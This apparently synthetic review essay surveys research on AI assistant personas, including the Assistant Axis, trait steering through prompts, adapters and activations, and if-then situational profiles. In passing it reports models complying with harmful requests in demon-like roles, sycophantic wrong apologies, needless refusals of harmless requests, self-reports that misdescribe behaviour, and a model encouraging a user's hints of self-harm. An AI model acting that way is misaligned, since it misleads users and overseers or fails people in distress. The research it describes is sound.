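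### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used this first component as the starting point for a simpler measure, the Assistant Axis:

a = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

This subtraction has the same form as the one used for a persona vector, with the default assistant in place of a trait and the other roles in place of its absence. At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between the axis and the first component was above 0.71, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models, where the first component might measure something else.

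In Qwen, the traits at the assistant's end of the axis include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the far end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. A model can be anywhere along the axis, as a trait view requires. But this is an odd trait, because it measures how much the model resembles one particular character. Someone who believes in types could read it as distance from the centre of the assistant type.

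A single scale, distance from the assistant, is not enough to predict how a persona will behave. In Qwen, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and then asked for something harmful, its position on this scale correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it complied. Distance from the assistant allows bad behaviour but doesn't determine it, so a useful trait description would need at least one more scale to separate angels from demons.

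The axis seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues took the replies that the post-trained Gemma had written, ran them through its base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components matched those of the post-trained model with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Because the post-trained model wrote the replies, this shows that the base model distinguishes the same characters, but not that it would play them in the same way unprompted.

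A second test addresses that weakness. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant made the completions more likely to describe a therapist or consultant, or someone friendly, kind or helpful, and less likely to describe someone with a religious or spiritual purpose.

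These results fit a trait account, in which post-training moves a model along a scale it learned from human writing. They fit the persona selection model equally well, since its characters come from the same writing. The details count slightly against the axis being a single human trait, because Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious as well as more agreeable, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

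### How much the map covers

Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 replies to real users' ordinary messages. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies, which persona space does not need to capture. The "70% of the variance" in the table therefore refers to differences among averaged roles, not to everything a model does.

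The choice of roles also affects the result. Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the list of roles, so it may reflect one model's ideas about which characters exist. A list with twice as many ghosts and demons would give more weight to the differences among them. Lu and colleagues suspect that they have missed some dimensions. They also think it is probably wrong in some respects to assume that a single straight direction represents the assistant. Part of the persona may be in the model's weights without appearing in its activations.

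The three models were also already well behind the frontier when the study came out, and Lu and colleagues ran them without extended reasoning, with Qwen's thinking mode switched off. Repeating the study on a commercial assistant would require access to its activations. Because the three models agree strongly on the first component, it is reasonable to expect a similar one in larger models. There is less reason to expect this of the smaller components, which already differ among the three.

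### Graded prompts for the Big Five

Some older research tries to set traits directly. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for nine levels of each Big Five trait. They used 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". The model then rated how well each of 300 statements described it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

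Researchers prompted twelve models to express traits at nine levels and measured the rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score. In eleven of the models, the average correlation across traits was at least 0.80. But a rank correlation mainly measures whether scores rise in the right order, so a model with only two settings, which jumped from low to high between the fourth and fifth levels, would still have a correlation of 0.87. The scores themselves are more convincing evidence of a smooth scale. In Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, a Google model, they rose steadily with the requested level, which a single jump wouldn't produce.

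Prompts shifted some models' scores much more than others'. The maximum possible change between the lowest and highest prompts was 4 points. The average change was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model with a known size, and 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

When a prompt targeted one trait, the others mostly stayed the same. Flan-PaLMChilla's typical openness score remained near 3 whichever other trait the prompt targeted. Its conscientiousness and neuroticism scores changed more, but less than when a prompt targeted them.

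All the models were harder to control when Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits at once, asking for each to be either extremely high or extremely low. In Flan-PaLM 8B, the gap between low and high agreeableness was 1.75 points when the prompt set that trait alone and 0.64 when it set all five. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the average gap stayed above 2.5 points. Serapio-García and colleagues attribute this to larger models' greater capacity to attend to several instructions at once. If so, much of the apparent interference between traits comes from the difficulty of following a complicated prompt, and better models should show less of it.

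A more serious worry is that the test is nearly circular. A model that is told "you are extremely talkative" and then asked whether it is talkative may be showing little more than reading comprehension. The researchers therefore had four of the models write social media posts in the same characters and used separate software to rate the personality in the text. The ratings followed the requested levels fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.82. The model's questionnaire scores also predicted the ratings better (a correlation of 0.67) than people's scores predict ratings of their own posts (0.38).

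The higher figure probably doesn't mean that models have more consistent personalities than people, because the same instruction governed both the questionnaire and the posts, whereas nobody tells a person to be "extremely anxious" before they write online. These experiments show that a model can play a role at many intensities, but they are weaker evidence about the assistant's own dispositions, since a model can play a role without changing its underlying persona.

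The posts also contained things the prompts hadn't asked for. When Flan-PaLM 540B played someone with extremely low openness, some of the text expressed conservative political views. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the training data links certain traits to certain kinds of people. A developer who used such a prompt to make an assistant more conventional might also change its politics.

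A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that models can reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user. What graded prompts produce may be accurately described as mimicry.

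### Persona cartography

Changing a model's weights is a better test of whether traits belong to the persona, because the change remains without the prompt. *Personality Vector* (2025) describes an early method that subtracts the original model's weights from those of a version fine-tuned for one Big Five trait, multiplies the difference by a number that sets the trait's intensity, and adds the result to other models' weights.

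Baines and colleagues took this further in 2026. They trained low-rank adapters, which are compact sets of weight changes that someone can add to a model or take away. There were ten, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five, plus a control that was meant to leave all five alone. With W for the original weights and ΔW for an adapter's changes, the combined model is

W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + …

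where each s is a setting that the developer can choose after training. A setting of 0.5 applies half the change, and a negative one reverses it.

The settings worked roughly as intended on Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which Baines and colleagues ran their full set of tests. Increasing a setting strengthened the trait, and reversing an adapter that raised a trait lowered that trait. The same approach also affected behaviour that nobody had described in trait terms. Gemma 3 27B tends to express frustration and desperation when given an unsolvable puzzle, and neuroticism adapters reduced or increased this behaviour depending on their direction.

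The scales extend only so far. Higher settings damaged the models' general abilities, though the damage seemed milder in larger models. Baines and colleagues also adapted a model trained only on text from before 1930 and asked it how to resist returning to a distracting habit. At moderate settings of the adapter that lowers conscientiousness, it gave ordinary advice. At 1.5 it produced a long complaint about how much it disliked being disturbed, and at 2 it replied "by not going back." This is one anecdote about an unusual model whose results were mixed overall, but it suggests that equal steps in a setting need not change character by equal amounts.

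Combining adapters is a stronger test of whether traits are separate. Baines and colleagues applied an adapter that lowers conscientiousness together with one that raises extraversion. The score for each trait was close to what its adapter had produced alone. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

Raising agreeableness made Llama less likely to comply with harmful requests but more likely to refuse harmless ones. Raising conscientiousness as well kept most of the benefit while adding few needless refusals. The researchers found this better persona by adjusting two scales together, which is difficult to describe as choosing a character from a list.

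However, each adapter also affected traits other than its own, though less strongly. Baines and colleagues suggest that the models that supplied the training examples may associate certain traits with each other, and they point out that the Big Five are somewhat correlated in people too.

Some of the side effects probably come from the training rather than from links between traits. After a user challenged a correct answer, the control adapter made Llama apologise wrongly almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Anyone who compared the agreeableness adapter only with the original model would have attributed to agreeableness an effect that the training procedure alone could produce.

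The Big Five may also be the wrong scales for a language model. Baines and colleagues ran 2,500 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, gave it a 72-item questionnaire after each one, and looked for the factors that best explained the answers. They found four, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution, and these partly reappeared in other models. They also trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it, and both reduced epistemic caution. If the two traits were simply linked, the adapters should have moved epistemic caution in opposite directions, so the reduction looks like another side effect of the training.

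### Whether traits are separate in the activations

Geometry offers another way to test for independence. Imagine that the invented model also has a direction for warmth, w = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its cosine similarity with the flattery direction u is

(0.6 × 0) + (0 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.64

so steering towards flattery by 2.5 also raises the warmth reading by 2.5 × 0.64 = 1.6. If the two directions were at right angles, or orthogonal, the warmth reading wouldn't change at all.

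Researchers disagree about which of these cases real models resemble. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports several nearly orthogonal directions for the Big Five. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that its directions are neither orthogonal nor independent, and that agreeableness and openness, for example, are correlated. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Kang and colleagues successfully added vectors when these were approximately orthogonal, while Bhandari and colleagues found that the Big Five directions depended on one another.

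Part of the disagreement may be about how small a cosine similarity has to be for two directions to count as nearly orthogonal. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size, or one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 would look "nearly orthogonal" on a chart but would be more than ten times what chance produces. Similar numbers could therefore be described as close to a right angle in one paper and far from chance in another.

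Trait directions at right angles in a model's activations don't guarantee separate behaviour, because later layers process the steered activation further and may combine directions that were independent earlier on. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steering reliably changed answers to multiple-choice and rating questions, but explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode it. The paper suggests that a trait might occupy a small group of directions instead of one, or that the relationship might not be linear at all. Either would make a trait harder to control with a single setting, though the trait could still vary by degree.

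*Activation-Space Personality Steering* removed the overlap between trait directions, which made them more independent but much less effective. The paper attributes this to the altered directions pushing the model away from its normal activations. If that is right, the overlap is part of how the model represents each trait, and developers can't simply subtract it to control each trait separately.

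Psychologists treat the Big Five as separate traits even though they are weakly correlated in people, so requiring complete independence would be too strict. But the persona vectors that Lu and colleagues extracted overlap heavily. Four to seven components accounted for 70% of the variance among their vectors for 240 traits, so a developer who adjusted one trait would usually change many others.

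## The case that the situation matters more than either

Supporters of a third view doubt that an assistant's character carries over from one situation to another, as both the type and trait models assume. They think an assistant's behaviour depends mostly on what the user wants, the wording of the prompt and what has already happened in the conversation, so a general description of its character predicts little. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for decades.

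### Mischel and the if-then profile

The psychologist Mischel reviewed the evidence for human traits in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). If people have broad traits, a student who is more conscientious than her classmates in lectures should also be more conscientious than them in the library. Psychologists measure this with a cross-situational correlation, which is high when people keep roughly the same rank order from one situation to the next. The correlations researchers had found since the 1920s were mostly low, though above zero. Funder (2009) credits the book with making possible a more realistic view of what personality tests can do, because it stated the problem in terms of correlations.

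Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that people can have stable personalities despite low correlations. In their view, much of what is stable about a person is a pattern of responses to situations, which they write in the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y".

Their main evidence came from a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded each child's behaviour in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child was friendly, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them time out. Because some situations make nearly everyone more aggressive, the researchers scored each child relative to the others in the same situation. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than average after a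 warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average towards a friendly child. Child 28's aggression was highest relative to the other children's when another child was friendly.

The researchers then split each child's record into two sets of occasions and compared the patterns. If only a child's general level of aggression mattered, the remaining variation would be noise, and the average correlation between the two patterns would be zero. The actual averages were 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. These correlations are moderate at best, so even in people an if-then profile leaves much behaviour unexplained.

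Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed observations of 63 students at Carleton College. Students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their if-then profiles were much more stable, with a correlation of nearly 0.5, compared with almost zero for students who saw themselves as inconsistent. The students' sense of having a steady character may therefore have come from the stability of their profiles.

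This method works only if researchers categorise situations sensibly. Mischel and Shoda object to categories such as "the dining hall" or "woodworking", because a profile for the dining hall is little use elsewhere. They prefer psychological features, such as criticism or lack of attention, which can occur in many places. For an AI assistant, "the user disputes a correct answer" would be a better category than "a coding session", since users can dispute answers on any subject. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) draws on this research to propose "situational personality steering" for language models.

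### Two assistants with the same average warmth

Suppose someone scores two assistants for warmth from 0 to 10, averaging over many conversations in each of four situations. The numbers are invented.

| If the user... | then Assistant A's warmth is | and Assistant B's warmth is |
|---|---|---|
| wants help with code | 3 | 6 |
| describes a bereavement | 9 | 4 |
| disputes a correct answer | 2 | 7 |
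| thanks the assistant | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Two assistants can have the same overall warmth score but be warm in different situations. For example, Assistant A is warmest when someone is grieving, while Assistant B is warmest when someone challenges it, which may be an early sign of flattery. A developer choosing between them for a bereavement charity would want to know about this difference.

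Each score is the sum of several parts:

warmth = overall average + assistant + situation + (assistant × situation) + chance

The "assistant" term is how much warmer one assistant is than the other in general, which is what a trait score measures. The "situation" term is how much warmth a situation produces in any assistant. The bracketed term is the remainder specific to a particular assistant in a particular situation, and it contains the if-then profile. Here the assistant term is zero for both, so all of the difference between them is in the bracketed term. Subtracting the average of the two assistants in each row leaves Assistant A at −1.5, +2.5, −2.5 and +1.5, and Assistant B at the same values with the signs reversed.

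This table could fit either types or traits. Someone who favours types might call A the counsellor and B the people-pleaser, while someone who favours traits might replace warmth with narrower scales, such as warmth towards people in distress. Either description would work if the pattern recurred in new conversations. The situational view becomes a rival to both in its stronger form, which is that an assistant has no such pattern, or has one only in a few areas, and that its behaviour otherwise depends on the conversation.

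### An underspecified character

The assistant's history gives the stronger claim some support. In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the assistant is a character with little substance, which began highly underspecified and which models filled in partly from what people say about language models. The fourteen sample conversations that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 could establish that the assistant was helpful and polite, but could hardly settle how it should treat a user who had fallen in love with it, or what it should do when kindness and honesty conflicted.

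If this is right, an assistant should behave consistently where training has specified its behaviour and adapt to the conversation where it has not. This prediction is more useful than the claim that everything depends on context, because it allows for some stable dispositions and explains them.

Anthropic lists nostalgebraist's essay among the precursors of the persona selection model, so people who think the assistant is a definite character can also cite it. In both accounts, the model writes the lines of a character it had to infer. The accounts differ in how far post-training has narrowed down that character. An assistant that developers have trained heavily since 2021 may be much better specified than the one in the original prompt.

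In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) replies that people are more like this than they usually admit. Improvising actors play several characters with one body, and many people change how they speak depending on who they are with. Kind thinks even someone who speaks "as themselves" is speaking as a character they have chosen. This weakens the contrast between assistants and people but doesn't remove it, because people's bodies, memories and needs persist between situations and limit which characters they can keep up. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh has fewer such limits.

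A related but still speculative proposal is that a model might have only a stable temperament, which makes some personalities more likely than others, and that the personality itself develops in conversation. The proposal compares the model to a set of genes, since identical twins have the same genes but develop different personalities. Persona vectors would then measure temperament, so a high reading for "evil" would mean that the model could easily support a personality that does harm in certain situations, not that it would be harmful in every conversation.

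The proposal describes a personality as a pattern of movement between states. Imagine an assistant whose replies are either careful or playful. After a careful reply, the chance that the next is playful is 10%, and after a playful reply, the chance that the next is careful is 30%. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so if p is the share of playful replies,

p × 0.30 = (1 − p) × 0.10

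which gives p = 0.25. If the chances of switching were 1% and 3% instead, p would still be 0.25. But a playful spell would last about 33 replies on average (1 divided by 0.03) instead of about three. In a conversation of ten replies, the assistant that rarely switches would usually be careful throughout or playful throughout, and an observer might well conclude that it had two distinct characters. The assistant that switches often would look like a single, moderately playful one.

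Testing the temperament proposal would require conversations long enough for a model to settle into a pattern. Most evidence comes from shorter exchanges and addresses the simpler question of whether a model's description of its own character matches its behavior.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

If a model has broad traits and can report them, its answers to a personality questionnaire should predict its behaviour in other tasks. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this on twelve post-trained models, ranging from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. They also did tasks that the researchers had adapted from psychology:

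- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones.
- For social bias, it matched words associated with different groups, such as typically White and Black names, to words such as "good" and "bad".
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence, then rated it again on review.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion.

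Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three system prompts and three randomness settings. Post-training made the questionnaire answers of six small models vary less than those of their base versions, by 40% on the Big Five and 45% on self-regulation.

The models' answers did little to predict their behaviour. Han and colleagues used research on people to set the direction in which each trait should affect each task. Agreeable people, for example, tend to be more sycophantic. The models matched the expected direction in 45% of cases for neuroticism and 62% for agreeableness, with the other traits in between. None of these figures was clearly different from the 50% that guessing would give. Some large models did better, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen 3 235B, but only Qwen's result was clearly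 above chance.

This is weaker evidence against traits than it appears. The analysis relied on variation within each model, which came only from changes in the prompt, the randomness setting and chance. If a model's agreeableness were perfectly stable, its questionnaire scores would barely vary, and nothing could correlate with them. The expected directions of the correlations may also be wrong for assistants. Developers try to train models to be pleasant without giving in to users, so a model could be stably agreeable without being sycophantic.

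A second experiment avoids the lack of variation. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, which greatly increased the agreeableness they reported but had little or no consistent effect on how often they adopted the user's opinion. Telling them to be self-controlled also changed their questionnaire answers but did not reliably change the risks they took with the cards. In experiments by Serapio-García and colleagues, similar prompts did change the personality that software detected in a model's social media posts. A persona prompt may therefore affect how a model writes more than what it decides.

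*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to an assistant's ordinary work. The researchers took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them as descriptions of how a model gives advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement that the model recommends doing this. A language model then turned each statement into scenarios with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that opposes it. The researchers kept the 2,262 scenarios that three human reviewers all approved, and ten other people chose the better action in each.

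Taubenfeld and colleagues gave 25 models a set of scenarios, each 20 times, and told them to commit to one action. Another model read the free-form answers and recorded which action they recommended. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone asked preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

The researchers compared this advice with the models' self-reports only in scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. A model that generally favours empathy might sensibly advise against it in an extreme case without its self-report being false. Even so, all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, while most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

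The mismatch depends partly on how tempting the scenarios made the impulsive action, since the midpoint of a questionnaire needn't correspond to choosing impulsively 50% of the time. A more serious problem for self-reports is that they often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive than others, a comparison that doesn't require the two scales to have the same midpoint.

The models' advice was consistent, though. Even when people were evenly divided, a model's 20 answers to the same scenario agreed more than 90% of the time on average. This fits an if-then profile, in which a model responds steadily to each situation in a way that a general trait score doesn't capture. Single answers from ten models of different families also agreed at least 83% of the time on average. In this study, knowing the scenario would usually help someone predict the advice more than knowing which assistant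 gave it.

### Finer questions and new sessions

A poor questionnaire doesn't show that a trait is absent. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note that broad traits only weakly predict specific acts even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The team, largely the same as in the earlier study, therefore tried a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains an action by a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. Instead of asking whether the model is cautious, as a Big Five item might, the new questionnaire asks whether it intends to flip cards carefully in this particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

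Kocielnik and colleagues used questionnaires and behavioural tasks to test 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Each task came either in the same session as the questionnaire, with the model's earlier answers still in context, or in a new session without them. The table gives the correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour for each kind of session. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two kinds of session.

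| Task | Questionnaire and behaviour, same session | Questionnaire and behaviour, new session | Behaviour across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same session, the finer questionnaire predicted honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, even when the answers were still in the model's context. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to the choice of questionnaire.

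The effect of context is clearest for sycophancy. A model's questionnaire answers were fairly similar in the two kinds of session, with a correlation of 0.59, but its behaviour was not. For Qwen 235B, sycophantic behaviour had a correlation of −0.96 between the two, so the conditions that made the model more sycophantic after the questionnaire made it less so without one. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had primed the models, which tended to adopt whatever policy they had just evaluated. An evaluator who asked about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same conversation would have measured an effect of the questions.

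The results for implicit bias were quite different. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it gave more stereotyped answers, and this reversed link held across sessions. The stereotyped behaviour was also almost identical from one session to the next. Together with the link for honesty, which partly held across sessions, this fits the idea that training has fixed some of the assistant's dispositions, while others depend on the conversation.

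The models also differed a good deal. With all four tasks combined, Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14 in a new session. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had correlations clearly above zero, and Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Priming can't explain why a correlation would strengthen once the model could no longer see its earlier answers. Some assistants may have more coherent characters than others, in which case no single conclusion would hold for all language models.

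Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 character descriptions to test whether the models had lacked an identity to be consistent with. The models' self-reports became more stable across sessions in three-quarters of the comparisons, but no additional model developed a clear link between self-report and behaviour. For honesty, the link weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

The finer questionnaire gives some support to the trait view, but it worked by building the situation into the question. A model's intention to flip cards carefully in one game is much narrower than general caution. Supporters of traits can argue more strongly that traits don't have to show up in self-reports. Persona vectors come from activations recorded while a model displays a trait, so they don't depend on the model describing itself accurately.

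### Assigned personas across repetitions and tasks

Some studies find that personas are very stable. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model described a working day and filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire with a maximum score of 36. Three language models that hadn't seen the instructions rated the descriptions on a matching scale. Five psychologists also rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the three models.

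The researchers ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, persona and prompt wording, 3,473 in total. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% in observer ratings. The model accounted for at most 2.6%, and the prompt wording for less than 1%. During longer conversations, observer ratings of the stronger personas declined, but self-reports did not.

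These percentages depend on the personas the researchers chose. The gap between low and high ADHD would far exceed most other sources of variation, and comparing two moderately different personas would give a lower figure. The main experiment also repeated one task. It shows that a model responds to the same instruction in the same way each time, which would also be expected if the situation determined everything.

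The gap between self-report and behaviour reappeared when the models had no assigned persona. Their self-reported symptom scores averaged 14.7, but observers' ratings of their descriptions averaged only 2.19. The default assistant seems to report moderate attention difficulties that don't appear in its writing.

A model's answers change more when the language or the questions change than when the same questions are repeated. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), nine models answered seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and English. The answers were reproducible enough to identify the model, but the profiles also varied with the language and the prompt. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people answer reworded versions of a personality scale consistently, while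 models do not. A model might therefore have one stable, recognisable profile in English and another in Chinese, with neither describing its personality in general.

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) varied the task in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* They gave five open models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. The models then answered surveys, wrote personal stories and social media posts, and responded to questions on topics such as music and family, in a single reply or a short conversation. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which characteristics showed in the open-ended text.

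They measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 when every response shows the same characteristic and 1 when the responses are evenly spread:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

Here P(x) is the share of responses that show characteristic x, and n is the number of possible characteristics. If nine out of ten responses from a "happy" persona seem happy and one seems sad, the entropy is about 0.47, so even a few exceptions raise it considerably. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average entropy across tasks was 0.07 for assigned happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics.

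The personas were most consistent in surveys, stories and social media posts. In the question-and-answer tasks, which are closest to how people use an assistant, the characteristics that Reusens and colleagues assigned were not significantly more consistent than those they left unassigned. This is partly because they scored a response that gave no sign of a characteristic as if it had been random, though leaving a characteristic out doesn't contradict it. An answer about music, for example, is unlikely to reveal a persona's politics. Even so, if a persona rarely affects ordinary conversation, it is of limited use for predicting it.

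Reusens and colleagues also found that the models tended to come across as happy, conscientious, agreeable and open unless an instruction or a stereotype led them to behave differently. They had trouble keeping up antagonistic or careless personas. This looks like a broad disposition that persists across tasks, as one would expect if post-training had specified the assistant's general manner more fully than its opinions or its response to pressure.

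### What averaging can and cannot recover

Averages can be stable even when single acts are not. Psychologists who defend traits have long made this point, and an old result called the Spearman–Brown formula gives it a precise form. If the typical correlation between two situations is r, then the correlation between averages over two separate sets of k situations is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.56 between averages over two sets of five situations, and 0.83 for sets of twenty. A weak tendency towards warmth that is almost invisible in one conversation can therefore produce a reliable difference between two assistants over many conversations. The formula assumes that the situations are about equally good samples of the same trait. Averages are easy to collect for AI, since a developer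 can run thousands of conversations overnight, and they suit comparisons between products.

Mischel and Shoda accept the arithmetic of averaging, but they compare an average to a city's climate, which is worth knowing but a poor guide to the weather on a given day. A company choosing an assistant for general office work might reasonably want an average warmth score. But that average would have hidden the conversation in which a model encouraged a distressed user's hints at self-harm among many pleasant conversations about code.

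An average also depends on the mix of situations. The two assistants in the invented table have equal warmth only because each situation counts equally. On a bereavement line where 70% of users describe a loss and the other three situations make up 10% each, Assistant A would average

0.7 × 9 + 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 6) = 7.4

and Assistant B would average 4.4. Neither assistant has changed, so a developer who saw different scores in two products might mistake a difference in users for a difference in character.

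However, if every new prompt counts as a new situation, the situational view's if-then table can record what an assistant has done but can't predict what it will do next. The camp researchers avoided this problem by asking children and staff to describe other children, then looking for features that recurred in their descriptions. The most important were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. Supporters of the situational view need a similarly short list for assistants, perhaps including whether the user is upset, whether they disagree and whether anything is at stake.

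With such a list, researchers could give many assistants several scenarios of each kind, repeat them in new sessions, and estimate each term in the warmth equation. A large assistant term would support broad traits or types. A large and repeatable bracketed term would support if-then profiles. If the situation term outweighed both, it would matter little which assistant someone used. The scenarios and code that Taubenfeld and colleagues have published would be a good place to start.

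## What statistics can show about clusters and scales

Suppose researchers score thousands of an assistant's conversations for several traits, so that each conversation becomes a point in a space with one dimension per trait. The most common methods of checking whether the points form separate clusters can give the same result even when they don't.

### Two characters or one scale

Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to map their 275 roles, and psychologists used factor analysis to derive the Big Five. Both methods work from covariances, which measure how much two traits rise and fall together. An invented example shows what covariances leave out.

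Take three traits (warmth, humour and curiosity) that each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. All three depend on one hidden variable, η, plus some noise:

warmth = 0.8η + noise

humour = 0.6η + noise

curiosity = 0.5η + noise

Statisticians call the multipliers loadings. If η has a variance of 1 and the noise in each trait is independent of everything else, the covariance of two traits is the product of their loadings:

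- warmth and humour: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- warmth and curiosity: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- humour and curiosity: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

η might be a continuous scale of sociability that follows a normal distribution. Or it might have only two values, +1 when the model plays a companion and −1 when it plays a clerk, each half of the time. These values average 0 and each is 1 away from that average, so the variance of η is still 1 and the covariances are still 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Principal component analysis would find a main component with 60% of the variance in either case. Collecting more conversations wouldn't help distinguish the two accounts this way, because both imply the same covariances.

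The same problem arises with more characters. Two cluster centres always lie on a line, three lie on a plane, and k + 1 fit into k dimensions. Bartholomew, and later Molenaar and von Eye, set out the general result that a model with k continuous factors and a model with k + 1 latent classes can fit the covariances equally well. The four main components of Gemma's role map could therefore reflect either four scales or five clusters.

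### What the shape of the scores adds

The companion and the clerk do affect the shape of the distributions. One measure of shape is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the standardised scores, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal curve and negative for a flat or two-peaked one. If every standardised score is +1 or −1, the average fourth power is 1, so the excess kurtosis is −2.

If the noise is normal, each trait's excess kurtosis equals η's excess kurtosis times the fourth power of the trait's loading. With two characters, η has an excess kurtosis of −2, so warmth has 0.8⁴ × (−2), or about −0.82, humour has −0.26 and curiosity has −0.13. If η is instead a normally distributed scale of sociability, all three are 0.

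With 1,000 conversations, the sampling error in excess kurtosis is about 0.15, so the −0.82 for warmth would be unmistakable. The effect on curiosity is so small that it would reach twice its sampling error only with about 6,000 conversations. A clearly negative value doesn't prove that there are two characters, because warmth would also have an excess kurtosis of −0.49 if sociability were a continuous scale with conversations spread evenly along it.

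Looking for two peaks can also miss two distinct types. An equal mix of two normal curves of the same width has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The companion and the clerk are 2.67 standard deviations apart in warmth, 1.5 in humour and 1.15 in curiosity. A plot of warmth would show two peaks, though the lowest point between them would be about 80% as high as the peaks. Plots of humour and curiosity would each show only one peak, even though every conversation came from one of two characters.

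If researchers combine the traits, giving more weight to those that separate the characters best, the combined scores of the companion and the clerk are 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the dip between the peaks falls to about half their height. A single smooth histogram is therefore weak evidence against types, and a test needs several traits that each distinguish the supposed characters well.

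### Mixture models and four human types

A Gaussian mixture model uses the whole shape of the data. It treats the points as a sum of several bell-shaped clouds:

density(x) = Σ_c π_c · N(x; μ_c, Σ_c)

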